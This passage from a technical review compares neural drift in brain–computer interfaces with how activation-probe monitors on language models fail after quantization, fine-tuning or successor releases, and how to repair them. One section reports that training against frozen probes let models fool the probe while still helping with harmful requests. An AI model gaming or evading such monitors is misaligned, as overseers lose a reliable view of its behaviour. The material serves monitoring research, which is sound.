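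Large recordings may help separate these causes. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) tracked more than 110,000 neurons in four cortical regions over 47 days as mice ran through a maze. They report that drift was coordinated across the regions, which could mean that the regions adjust to one another or that a shared factor, such as arousal or movement, affects them all.

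### Recalibrating a brain–computer interface

Drift is a practical problem for people with paralysis who control a computer through electrodes in the brain. Changes in the recording itself also affect their decoders. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* explains that within days or even hours, tiny movements of an electrode can change which neurons it picks up.

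*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of change together in 73 sessions over five years. The participant, T5, moved a cursor by attempting to move his hand while 192 electrodes recorded from his motor cortex. After one to two weeks, changes in baseline activity typically added a constant drift to the cursor, about 79% as strong as his maximum effort, which made control almost impossible.

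The relation between activity and direction changed too. The angle between the weights of decoders from different sessions rose to 71° after one to two weeks, and the typical R² fell from 0.39 to 0.21. Two decoders from the same session already differed by 41°, presumably largely because of fitting noise, so 71° overstates the true change.

The standard repair is scheduled recalibration. The person follows a fixed series of targets, so the researchers know the intended direction at every moment and can fit new weights. This works well, but the person can't use the device for anything else in the meantime.

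Baselines are easier to correct because subtracting each electrode's recent average requires no labels. In one session, this raised the R² of an old decoder from −0.21 to 0.23. In another session, where directional tuning had changed greatly, the old decoder scored −0.016 even with updated baselines, while a new decoder scored 0.53.

Coarser signals may stay decodable for longer. According to *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*, a fixed decoder predicted one monkey's intended eye movements from ultrasound images of the parietal cortex with better-than-chance accuracy for more than 900 days. Better than chance is a low standard, though, and such images can't distinguish individual neurons.

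### Aligning subspaces across days

Another repair keeps the old decoder and transforms the new activity to suit it. It assumes that the task occupies a few dimensions of the population activity, and that the pattern within those dimensions stays similar while individual electrodes change. One version, called factor analysis stabilisation, uses a Procrustes step, which finds the best rotation between two sets of points:

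1. On each day, describe the activity of d electrodes with k underlying signals. A d × k matrix L, called the loadings, gives the contribution of each signal to each electrode.
2. Keep the electrodes whose loadings changed least between the two days.
3. Find the rotation O, possibly including a reflection, that minimises ‖L₁ − L₂O‖². If the singular value decomposition of L₂ᵀL₁ is USVᵀ, the answer is O = UVᵀ.
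4. Multiply the new day's signals by Oᵀ and pass them to the old decoder.

Suppose that on day 1, electrode A carries the first signal and electrode B the second. On day 2, the analysis returns different axes, so A carries the second signal and B carries the first with its sign reversed. Signals of (2, 3) on day 2 then mean readings of 3 on A and −2 on B. The Procrustes step converts the signals to (3, −2), which the day 1 decoder can use. This works only if A and B have kept their roles. If few electrodes are stable and the activity is nearly symmetrical, as it is when a person moves equally in all directions, many rotations fit almost equally well.

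Canonical correlation analysis doesn't need stable electrodes. It compares signals from matched moments on two days and looks for a weighted sum of each day's signals, with weights a and b, such that the two sums are as strongly correlated as possible:

correlation = aᵀC₁₂b / √(aᵀC₁₁a × bᵀC₂₂b)

C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the covariances within each day, and C₁₂ is the covariance between the days. The method then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. All the pairs come from one singular value decomposition, C₁₁^(−1/2) C₁₂ C₂₂^(−1/2) = USVᵀ. The weights for day 1 are the columns of C₁₁^(−1/2)U, those for day 2 are the columns of C₂₂^(−1/2)V, and S contains the correlations. Unlike a rotation, this alignment can also stretch the activity.

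Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, applied this method to recordings from two people with paralysis, made over 1,106 and 871 days as they imagined reaching for targets. They reduced each day's recording to ten dimensions with PCA, aligned every pair of days, and classified the target. The table gives the average accuracy across pairs of days.

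| Brain area | Chance | Original signals | Aligned signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodmann area 5 | 25% | 34.6% | 63.7% |
| Anterior intraparietal area | 25% | 35.4% | 51.2% |
| Junction of two parietal grooves | 12.5% | 25.5% | 45.8% |

PCA without the alignment gave about the same results as the original signals. The gain from alignment is large, but the researchers fitted each alignment to all the data from both days, including the trials they then classified. Matching moments across days also normally requires knowing what the person was trying to do. Bashford and colleagues acknowledge that a device in use could not work this way, because the method needs future as well as past data.

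Alignment also doesn't show that any particular neuron has kept its role. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* uses the same method to align activity from different monkeys making the same reaches, and those monkeys have no neurons in common.

Wilson and colleagues tested Procrustes alignment on pairs of T5's recording sessions in which correcting the baseline alone already gave a usable decoder. Correcting the baseline achieved a typical score of 0.78 relative to full recalibration with labels, and alignment achieved about 0.9. Alignment failed when tuning had rotated by more than roughly 90°.

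Aligning each day with the one before keeps the rotations small, and multiplying them together links the newest day to the first. But the errors accumulate. In two dimensions, if each daily rotation is wrong by an independent error of about 3°, the total error after 60 days is typically about 23°. In a 60-day simulation, this chained alignment lasted much longer than a single alignment, but the simulated user took about twice as long to reach targets as with daily recalibration. More data did not remove errors already made.

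### Using the person's own corrections

Wilson and colleagues' alternative infers the labels from how the person moves the cursor. It divides the screen into a 20 × 20 grid and assumes that the target usually stays in place and that the cursor generally moves towards it. A hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen states from noisy observations, then finds the most likely series of targets. The method uses the direction from the cursor to the inferred target as the label for fitting new weights, and gives more influence to moments when the target is more certain.

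This method can correct old errors because the person sees the cursor move off course and steers it back, so even a poor decoder's output eventually reveals the target. After 60 simulated days, trials took an average of 1.50 seconds with this method, 1.54 with labelled recalibration and 9.57 with the original decoder. T5 then used the method for 28 days without any labelled recalibration, and it generally did better than alignment or a fixed decoder with baseline correction.

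The method also failed on distant sessions when the researchers applied it to old recordings, where nobody could react to the decoder's mistakes. Probes on language models also lack this kind of correction.

### Nineteen months of use at home

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test of these ideas in daily life so far. A man whom amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) had left paralysed and barely able to speak intelligibly used an implant with 256 electrodes at home for 19 months. He used it for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. He rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct, including those he corrected himself. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the final version of the decoder got 99.2%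 of the words right.

The speech decoder recalibrated itself in the background. Most of the network was shared across days, but each day had its own small input layer to adjust for changes in the signals. After five or six new sentences, the system created that day's layer and began fine-tuning the network on a mixture of new sentences and ones from three earlier days. It held back about a third of the new sentences and kept an update only if it improved performance on them. The man could choose to start each day with up to 20 prompted sentences. For longer training runs between sessions, the researchers also used everyday sentences that he had confirmed as correct. His ratings provided labels without interrupting him, but they were biased towards sentences the decoder could already handle.

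Cursor control still needed a calibration task every day. Replacing the linear decoder with a recurrent network cut the total time from 16.9 to 9.2 minutes a day, and the time before the participant first gained control from 2.0 to 0.8 minutes.

Card and colleagues also found that the underlying signals were quite stable. On three of the four electrode arrays, the pattern of changes in activity between rest and speech had a cosine similarity above 0.6 even between days more than 18 months apart. The cosine similarity of T5's decoder weights had fallen to about 0.33 within two weeks. The two numbers measure different things, since an electrode can respond to speech just as strongly while the sounds it responds to change. The system was changed several times during the trial, so its success can't be credited to background recalibration alone.

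## What happens to a fixed probe when the model is updated

The weights of a deployed language model change only when a developer updates the model, unlike the neural code in many brain areas, which drifts over time. An overseer can therefore know when to check a probe again. Three kinds of update are common. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower set of examples. A new release can change everything at once, for example when a developer turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant.

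Much fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a weight matrix W entry by entry, it learns two thin matrices and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank is 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. A variant called QLoRA trains the same kind of addition on top of a quantized model.

### Twelve updates and four monitors

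*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measures how much model updates harm a probe that is not retrained. Duan trained linear probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for four yes-or-no monitoring tasks. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and the five probes per layer were trained on different subsamples.

The twelve updates were five quantization methods, three LoRA fine-tunes, the same three fine-tunes with the LoRA update merged into the weights, and one QLoRA fine-tune. Three of the quantization methods had no public Gemma version, which left 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, task, update, layer and subsample.

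| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Drops of 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only, other methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
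| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization barely harmed the probe, probably because, unlike fine-tuning, it is designed to keep the model's outputs the same and so leaves most activations almost unchanged. Merging made no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the developer serves the model.

All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight fine-tunes, four for each model, so the evidence is narrower than the number of cells suggests. The LoRA and QLoRA results also aren't directly comparable, because the QLoRA model trained only on safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over training on general instructions, safety and the removal of personal information.

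The damage also depended strongly on what the probe detects. The next table includes the quantized models.

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before the update | Median change | Drops of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
| Unsafe requests among similar-sounding safe ones | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% |

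One fine-tune trained the models to rewrite text without personal information, which may have changed the directions that the first probe reads. But fine-tuning on safety data left the last probe almost intact, so training a behaviour doesn't always break the related probe. The high-stakes prompts came from templates, and real prompts might give a different result.

Duan could partly predict which probes would fail from information available before the update, such as the layer, the task and the geometry of the original activations. On a held-out family of updates, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. On a held-out model, the predictor was barely better than such averages. A developer could use it to decide which probes to recheck first, but would still need to recheck them all.

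### Repairing the ranking without labels

In a sample of 42 cells, new probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the old probes had lost. The updated activations still contained the information, but the old probes' weights no longer matched it.

Duan therefore tried a repair similar to the alignment of brain recordings across days. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the new model, then fits a matrix A that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one. The original probe reads the result:

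score = w · (A × new activation) + b

Realigning a probe after an update is easier than in neuroscience, because running the same text through both versions of the model gives exactly matched pairs of activations. Of the 216 cells Duan selected for the test, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Controls with random rotations or mismatched pairs made the readings worse.

A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe's AUROC back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, and typical results were much better. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

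### How far a direction can turn

A probe can still work after a large change in the model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested four base models and two successors of each: an assistant model and a model distilled from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Between each base model and its successors, the direction in activation space from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet the AUROC of a probe carried over unchanged from the base model changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

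A simple model explains why the loss is small. If safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, and the best direction for separating them turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. For 30° this is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.90. The real probes did better, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation on the distilled models, perhaps because part of the rotation was at right angles to their weights and so didn't affect their scores.

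The prompts were the same kind used for Duan's most stable probe, so the two studies conflict less than they first seem to. The probes ranked prompts well, but with the threshold left at 0.5, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

### The same ranking with fifteen times the false alarms

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with a public successor, keeping the probe and threshold fixed. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two data sets, for a total of 18 cases. The table shows six of them.

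| Update | False alarms, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to assistant | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to assistant | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to assistant | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
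| OLMo-2-7B, between two stages of training | 1.1 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B assistant, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates because it is an average over many random splits of the benign prompts. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 cases, so Duan's criteria, which use AUROC, would not have classed any of these probes as out of date.

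The last row is more worrying for safety because it is the only case where the probe caught about half as many harmful prompts as before the update. In ten cases the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in the other seven it changed by less than a factor of two. Eight of the ten increases were among the nine cases that started from a base model, but those tests also gave assistants plain text without their usual chat format. Shire and Kim therefore don't attribute the difference to the type of update.

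### Why a graded reading suffers more than a flag

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the top 1% of them. If an update raises every score, benign and harmful, by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold will flag 15% of benign prompts, but AUROC will stay the same.

The consequences are worse for a reading meant to measure a degree. For example, a risk probe might convert its raw score s to a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and give accurate readings until an update adds 2 to every score.

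| Request | Score before | Reading before | Score after | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0.018 | −2 | 0.119 |
| B | −2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.500 |
| C | 0 | 0.500 | 2 | 0.881 |
| D | 2 | 0.881 | 4 | 0.982 |

With a threshold at a score of 1, the flag changes only for request C. But all four readings are wrong, and the reading for A is more than six times too high. An overseer who reviews every request with a risk above 2% would start reviewing A unnecessarily. A change in spread also preserves the ranking. If the update had halved the original scores instead, the reading for A would again be 0.119, and the reading for D would fall to 0.731.

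Real updates change both the average and the spread of a probe's scores. Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old benign scores to match the average and spread of the new ones. This reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases from their second set of updates, compared with 46 for a shift alone. In the 22 cases where the rate had changed noticeably, shifting and rescaling succeeded in 17 and a shift alone in 9.

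Nearly all tests of probes on updated models use yes-or-no labels, so they don't measure how far a graded reading moves. The closest evidence Shire and Kim cite is *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, an anonymous 2026 submission about probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. It found that further training mostly shifted the scores, which preserved the ranking but spoiled the calibration. The number of characters in a line would make a cleaner test because its true value doesn't depend on the model. A researcher could train a counting probe on a base model, test it on the assistant version, and report the error in characters.

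### Re-setting the threshold

A developer can repair the flag without new labels by keeping the benign prompts that set the original threshold. After an update, the developer runs 1,000 of them through the new model and sets the new threshold at the tenth-highest score. In the nine cases from Shire and Kim's first set of updates, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

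The same stored prompts can also be used to detect when an update has changed a probe's false-positive rate. Shire and Kim counted how many of them exceeded the old threshold before and after the update, across all the layers they had tested in the first set. Comparing the counts flagged 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate on other prompts had doubled or halved, and left 89% of the rest unflagged. A rule based on Duan's criteria flagged 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. The stored prompts must resemble the benign prompts on which the probe is used.

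Choosing a new threshold after the update doesn't restore the old detection rate. For the Mistral base model in the table above, the probe caught about 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after it with the new threshold. A new threshold also doesn't correct a graded reading. In the example with four requests, moving the threshold from 1 to 3 restores the original flags, but the probe's reading for request A is still 0.119.

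Correcting the readings requires estimating the shift and the change in spread, then undoing both. Shire and Kim tried a related repair on a probe that standardises each entry of the activation by subtracting its average over the training prompts and dividing by its spread. They recomputed these averages and spreads on the new model. When they used prompts that were half harmful, like the training set, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. When they used ordinary traffic, 99% of it benign, the rate was 5 to 24 times too high, because subtracting the average of mostly benign prompts gives a typical benign prompt the score that used to lie midway between benign and harmful. For a confidence probe, the equivalent mistake would be to recompute the averages on a set of easier questions.

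An update may change how confident a model is, which makes confidence probes harder to recalibrate than probes for harmful requests. A request is as harmful after an update as before it, so a developer can reuse old labels and expect the same readings on the same prompts. If the average confidence reading falls from 0.8 to 0.7, either the scale has shifted or the new model is less sure of its answers, and unlabelled scores can't distinguish the two. *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* shows formally that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update. The developer has to collect the new model's answers, mark them for correctness, and fit the rescaling again.

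### Why realignment can miss the scale

Realignment may preserve a probe's ranking of inputs without restoring the false-positive rate at its original threshold. Shire and Kim realigned activations by fitting two kinds of map from new activations to old ones, and kept the original probe and threshold. They tested each map on nine cases from each set of public updates and on nine LoRA fine-tunes of their own. With ridge regression, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a Procrustes map, which can rotate activations but not shrink them, it was off by that much in 13. AUROC had needed no repair in these cases before realignment, and it needed none afterward.

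One likely reason is that ridge regression pulls its estimates towards the average. Suppose it reduces the spread of all scores to 80% of the original. A threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the benign average is now 2.91 above it and flags 0.2% of benign prompts instead of 1%, although the order of the scores is unchanged. Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, because Shire and Kim predicted in advance how much spread each map would keep, and their prediction was wrong. A map can also reduce the average error over thousands of activation entries and still be inaccurate along the one direction that the probe reads.

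Realignment could also hide a real change in confidence. It makes the new model's activations resemble the old model's on the same questions, so if the new model is less confident about those questions, realignment will tend to remove that difference. A developer who realigns a confidence probe would still need to check it against freshly marked answers.

### Reading angles instead of coordinates

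Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map altogether. They choose a few hundred example texts as anchors and describe each new activation u by its angle to each anchor's activation a:

angle = arccos(u · a / (|u| |a|))

If an update rotates all activations together, these angles don't change, so a probe trained on them still works. After an update, the model only has to process the anchors again. The main version of the method joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so it can transfer a probe between models of different sizes.

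Such a probe was about as accurate as an ordinary one on the model it was trained on, and its AUROC fell less than an ordinary probe's after quantization, LoRA and QLoRA. Ordinary probes in the same experiments lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC under LoRA, averaged over layers, far more than in Shire and Kim's own fine-tunes. Shire and Kim could not explain the difference because the models, data and amount of training all differed.

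Probes transfer less reliably to an unrelated model. A probe that predicted whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct reached an AUROC of 0.78 when Bakker and Louizos moved it between four models, but only 0.52, close to chance, on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.79, so that model's activations did contain the information. These results again measure how well the probe ranks solutions. A rotation preserves the angles, but other changes can still shift the probe's readings.

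### Behaviour changes before the information disappears

Fine-tuning can change what a model writes long before it removes the underlying information. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the omitted rules. But when an omitted rule appeared in their input, they still represented it the same way as a kept rule with the same meaning, and used it to predict what came next. This ability declined only after many times as much training.

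The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Behaviour changes because many updates push in the same direction, so after t steps the weights have moved by about ηt. The slow loss of information comes from random differences between batches of training data, which partly cancel and so move the weights by only about η√t. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the number of steps before behaviour changes and quadruples the number before the information fades. Experiments at three learning rates matched this prediction.

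Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, and its ability to tell coherent French from shuffled French declined only afterwards. In existing code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the gap appeared only in some cases.

An old probe can become inaccurate after fine-tuning even if the model retains the information the probe reads. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model for 25, 100 or 400 steps, and the error in the probe's threshold was largest after 25 steps. At that point, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target on safety data and 1.6 times its target on general instructions. The scale of a probe's readings can therefore change early in fine-tuning, so even a short fine-tune may make a graded probe inaccurate.

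### Using probe scores to train the model

An update can also act on the probe's score directly, if developers use it as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares two ways of doing this. For each token of a response, a probe gives a score z that is positive for harmful or dishonest text, and training reduces

loss = max(0, 1 + z)

The loss is zero once z is −1 or lower. A second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary tasks. The probe stays frozen in one version, while in the other the researchers refit it to the current model's activations after every training step, using the same labelled responses each time.

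With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero, but the models still helped with harmful requests. Their average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the activations across the probe's boundary without changing the behaviour, so the probe's reading no longer measured harm.

Refitted probes worked much better. Harmful compliance fell sharply in versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that had few or no safeguards, though the models almost never refused openly. Instead, they often wrote broken text or misread the request. One model responded to a question about how to make a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". In Qwen3-14B, honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe at each layer and to 0.75 with several.

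New linear probes fitted after this training could still detect both properties. For harmfulness, their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The main test used labelled responses from existing collections, so it shows that the models still represented the difference between those responses. It is weaker evidence that a probe would catch a harmful response written by the trained model. Each refit also creates a new scale, so an overseer can't compare the degree of risk before and after training unless both probes have been calibrated.

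## Confidence: what probes recover and whether models use it

Animals can't report how sure they are, so researchers infer confidence from the rewards or time they will give up. In an opt-out task, the animal can decline a test and take a small, certain reward instead of risking failure for a larger one. In a waiting task, it makes a choice and then decides how long to wait for a reward that comes only if the choice was right. An animal with a usable sense of its own accuracy should decline tests it would probably fail and wait longer after choices that are probably right.

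In a 2009 experiment by Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen, monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. On some trials they could opt out for a small, certain reward, and they did so more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned the offer down, they were more accurate than on equally hard trials without the offer, so they weren't just avoiding weak motion. Neurons in LIP, the parietal area that Jeurissen and colleagues later silenced, fire strongly before a choice in one direction and weakly before a choice in the other. Their activity was in between before the monkeys opted out, so the recordings predicted when they would opt out. In 2008, Adam Kepecs and colleagues had found neurons in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex that tracked confidence in sorting odours, and rats waited longer for a reward when they were more confident.

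A language model can also decline a test by abstaining from a question. These animal tasks inspired *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). Most other research on confidence in language models measures only what a probe can decode.

### Four targets for a confidence probe

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney". Asked 100 times, it answers "Canberra" 60 times and "Sydney" 40 times. Asked how sure it is of "Sydney", it replies "85%". A probe could have any of four targets:

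| Target | Value for the answer "Sydney" |
|---|---|
| Correctness of this answer | 0 |
| Success rate over repeated samples | 0.60 |
| Output probability of this answer | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence | 0.85 |

Perfect probes for correctness, success rate, output probability and stated confidence would give four different readings here. The first two quantities depend on the right answer, while the other two depend only on the model.

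Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, work out how the first two targets are related. Let μ be the success rate on a question and s the reading. If a researcher scores s against the correctness of single answers, the expected Brier score is

(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The second term comes from the randomness of sampling, and no reading made before the answer can remove it. If μ = 0.6, a perfect reading has an expected Brier score of 0.24 against single answers and 0 against the success rate. Brier scores from papers with different targets are therefore not comparable.

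The success rate is a better target than the correctness of a single answer for predicting what repeated attempts will achieve. If a model's success rate on a problem is μ, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. A model with a 5% success rate therefore solves the problem within 64 attempts 96% of the time, but someone who knew only that one sampled answer was wrong would predict failure. Yang and colleagues predicted Qwen3-8B's success within 64 attempts on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Predictions based on perfect knowledge of whether one answer was correct had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for a probe trained on success rates.

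### Probes that read before the answer

Yang and colleagues estimated each success rate from 100 answers and trained linear probes to predict it from activations at the last token of the question, averaged over layers. They compared the probes with the confidence the model stated when asked how likely it was to solve the question. They also recalibrated the stated confidence with isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to fit a curve that never falls as the raw score rises. The table gives Brier scores against the success rate for TriviaQA (trivia questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

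| Data | Model | Stated | Stated, recalibrated | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.110 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.116 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.103 |
| GSM8K | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| GSM8K | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.029 |

For Olmo and Qwen on TriviaQA, recalibrating stated confidence with isotonic regression closes more than half of the gap between it and the probe. Comparing a trained probe with raw stated confidence therefore overstates what the activations add, because training on labels gives the probe the right scale, which raw stated confidence lacks. Isotonic regression can't reorder the questions, so the probe must also be better at telling which questions the model can answer.

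The result reverses for GPT-OSS-20B. Its recalibrated stated confidence beat the probe on six of seven data sets and tied on the other, and even its raw stated confidence beat it on five. Yang and colleagues still recommend probes because they take less compute than generating one token, but their advantage in accuracy depends on the model.

### Probes that read after the reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers has more information about whether it will be correct once it has finished reasoning. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic probe on activations at the last token before the final answer, using 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets, with ten answers per question. The table gives the expected calibration error for Qwen3-14B.

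| Data | Answers correct | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The EntityQuestions result is impressive because the probe was trained on much easier questions. A probe that had learned only the average success rate in training would always output about 0.73, giving an error of 0.46 on this dataset. The real probe lowered its estimates by the right amount, although its training included no EntityQuestions labels. It also ranked answers better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.91 versus 0.81). Results for a second model, Ministral-3-8B, were similar, and the best layers in both models were about 60% to 65% of the way through the network.

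The low error on SimpleQA is less informative, because a probe that always output 0.07 would have an even lower error. In Ministral, the probe's AUROC on SimpleQA was only 0.63, so it was little help in finding the few correct answers.

The TriviaQA probe's scale also failed to transfer to mathematics. On MATH-500, the probe still ranked answers well, but its readings no longer matched the share of answers that were correct. A developer would need labelled maths answers to correct the scale.

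Xi and colleagues then tested the probe on the harder task of choosing among several sampled answers to each question. Selecting the answer with the highest reading did about as well as taking the most common answer, and far worse than an ideal selector. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.65 in Qwen and 0.64 in Ministral. The probe mainly detects which questions the model tends to answer correctly, so its reading resembles a success rate even though its training labels described single answers.

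Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, found another limit on transfer. They trained linear probes on language models that compare two responses and choose the better one, minimising the Brier score of the predicted chance that the choice was right. With Llama 70B as the judge, the probe reduced the calibration error from 0.131 to 0.025 on held-out data similar to its training set, and from 0.145 to 0.077 on JudgeBench, a harder unfamiliar test. On the easier RewardBench, the error rose from 0.045 to 0.067 because the probe's estimates were too low, while the judge's own confidence, usually too high, happened to match its high accuracy. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that caution may be desirable where errors have serious consequences, which may be true for an alarm, but underconfident estimates are still inaccurate as probabilities.

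Good calibration may not be enough for an overseer deciding when to trust a model. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers from people and models on 3,957 safety-related items. A panel of people was right and Claude Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a perfect rule for choosing between the two would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tested 260 combinations of data sets, confidence signals from the models' outputs, calibration methods and pairings of people with models. Even the best rule for each combination was, on average, 0.3 percentage points less accurate than whichever of the people or the model was more accurate alone. Recalibration improved the probabilities but did not identify more of the errors.

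### When the output probability is already good

In a multiple-choice test, the simplest confidence score is the probability the model gives its chosen option. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, tried to improve on this score by following how the answer forms from layer to layer. Each layer of a transformer contains a feedforward network that adds a vector to the residual stream. Eusebi and colleagues added up these vectors and described the resulting path with eleven features per layer. One feature is the straight-line distance from the start of the path to its end, divided by the path's length. It is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. A sparse linear probe combined the features with the output probability.

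The measure was the error rate among the answers a model would keep if it withheld its least confident ones, averaged over every possible cut-off. Rescaling a score can't change this measure, so any gain must come from better ranking. Across nine models and five data sets, the probe improved on the output probability in 41 of 45 cases. For questions about document summaries, the average error fell by 10 to 21 percentage points. For CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test on which most models' output probabilities already ranked answers well, the results ranged from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 0.2.

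The probe was trained separately on each data set, with thousands of labelled examples, so some of the gain may reflect features of a particular test. Even so, a developer should check the output probability first, since a probe adds little where that already works.

### Value neurons and progress during reasoning

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports that less than 1% of the entries in an activation are enough to predict whether a model will succeed. The paper calls these entries value neurons, after neurons in the brain that represent the expected value of a situation.

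To find them, the researchers trained a small two-layer network on the activations at every token of a response. They trained its prediction at each token to match its prediction at the next, and its last prediction to match the outcome, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard way to learn long-term predictions. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights and tested the remaining ones on the question alone, before the model had written anything. The table gives average AUROC over four models and two data sets, one of maths problems and one of science questions.

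| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Linear probe on the full activation | 0.60 |
| Question length | 0.62 |
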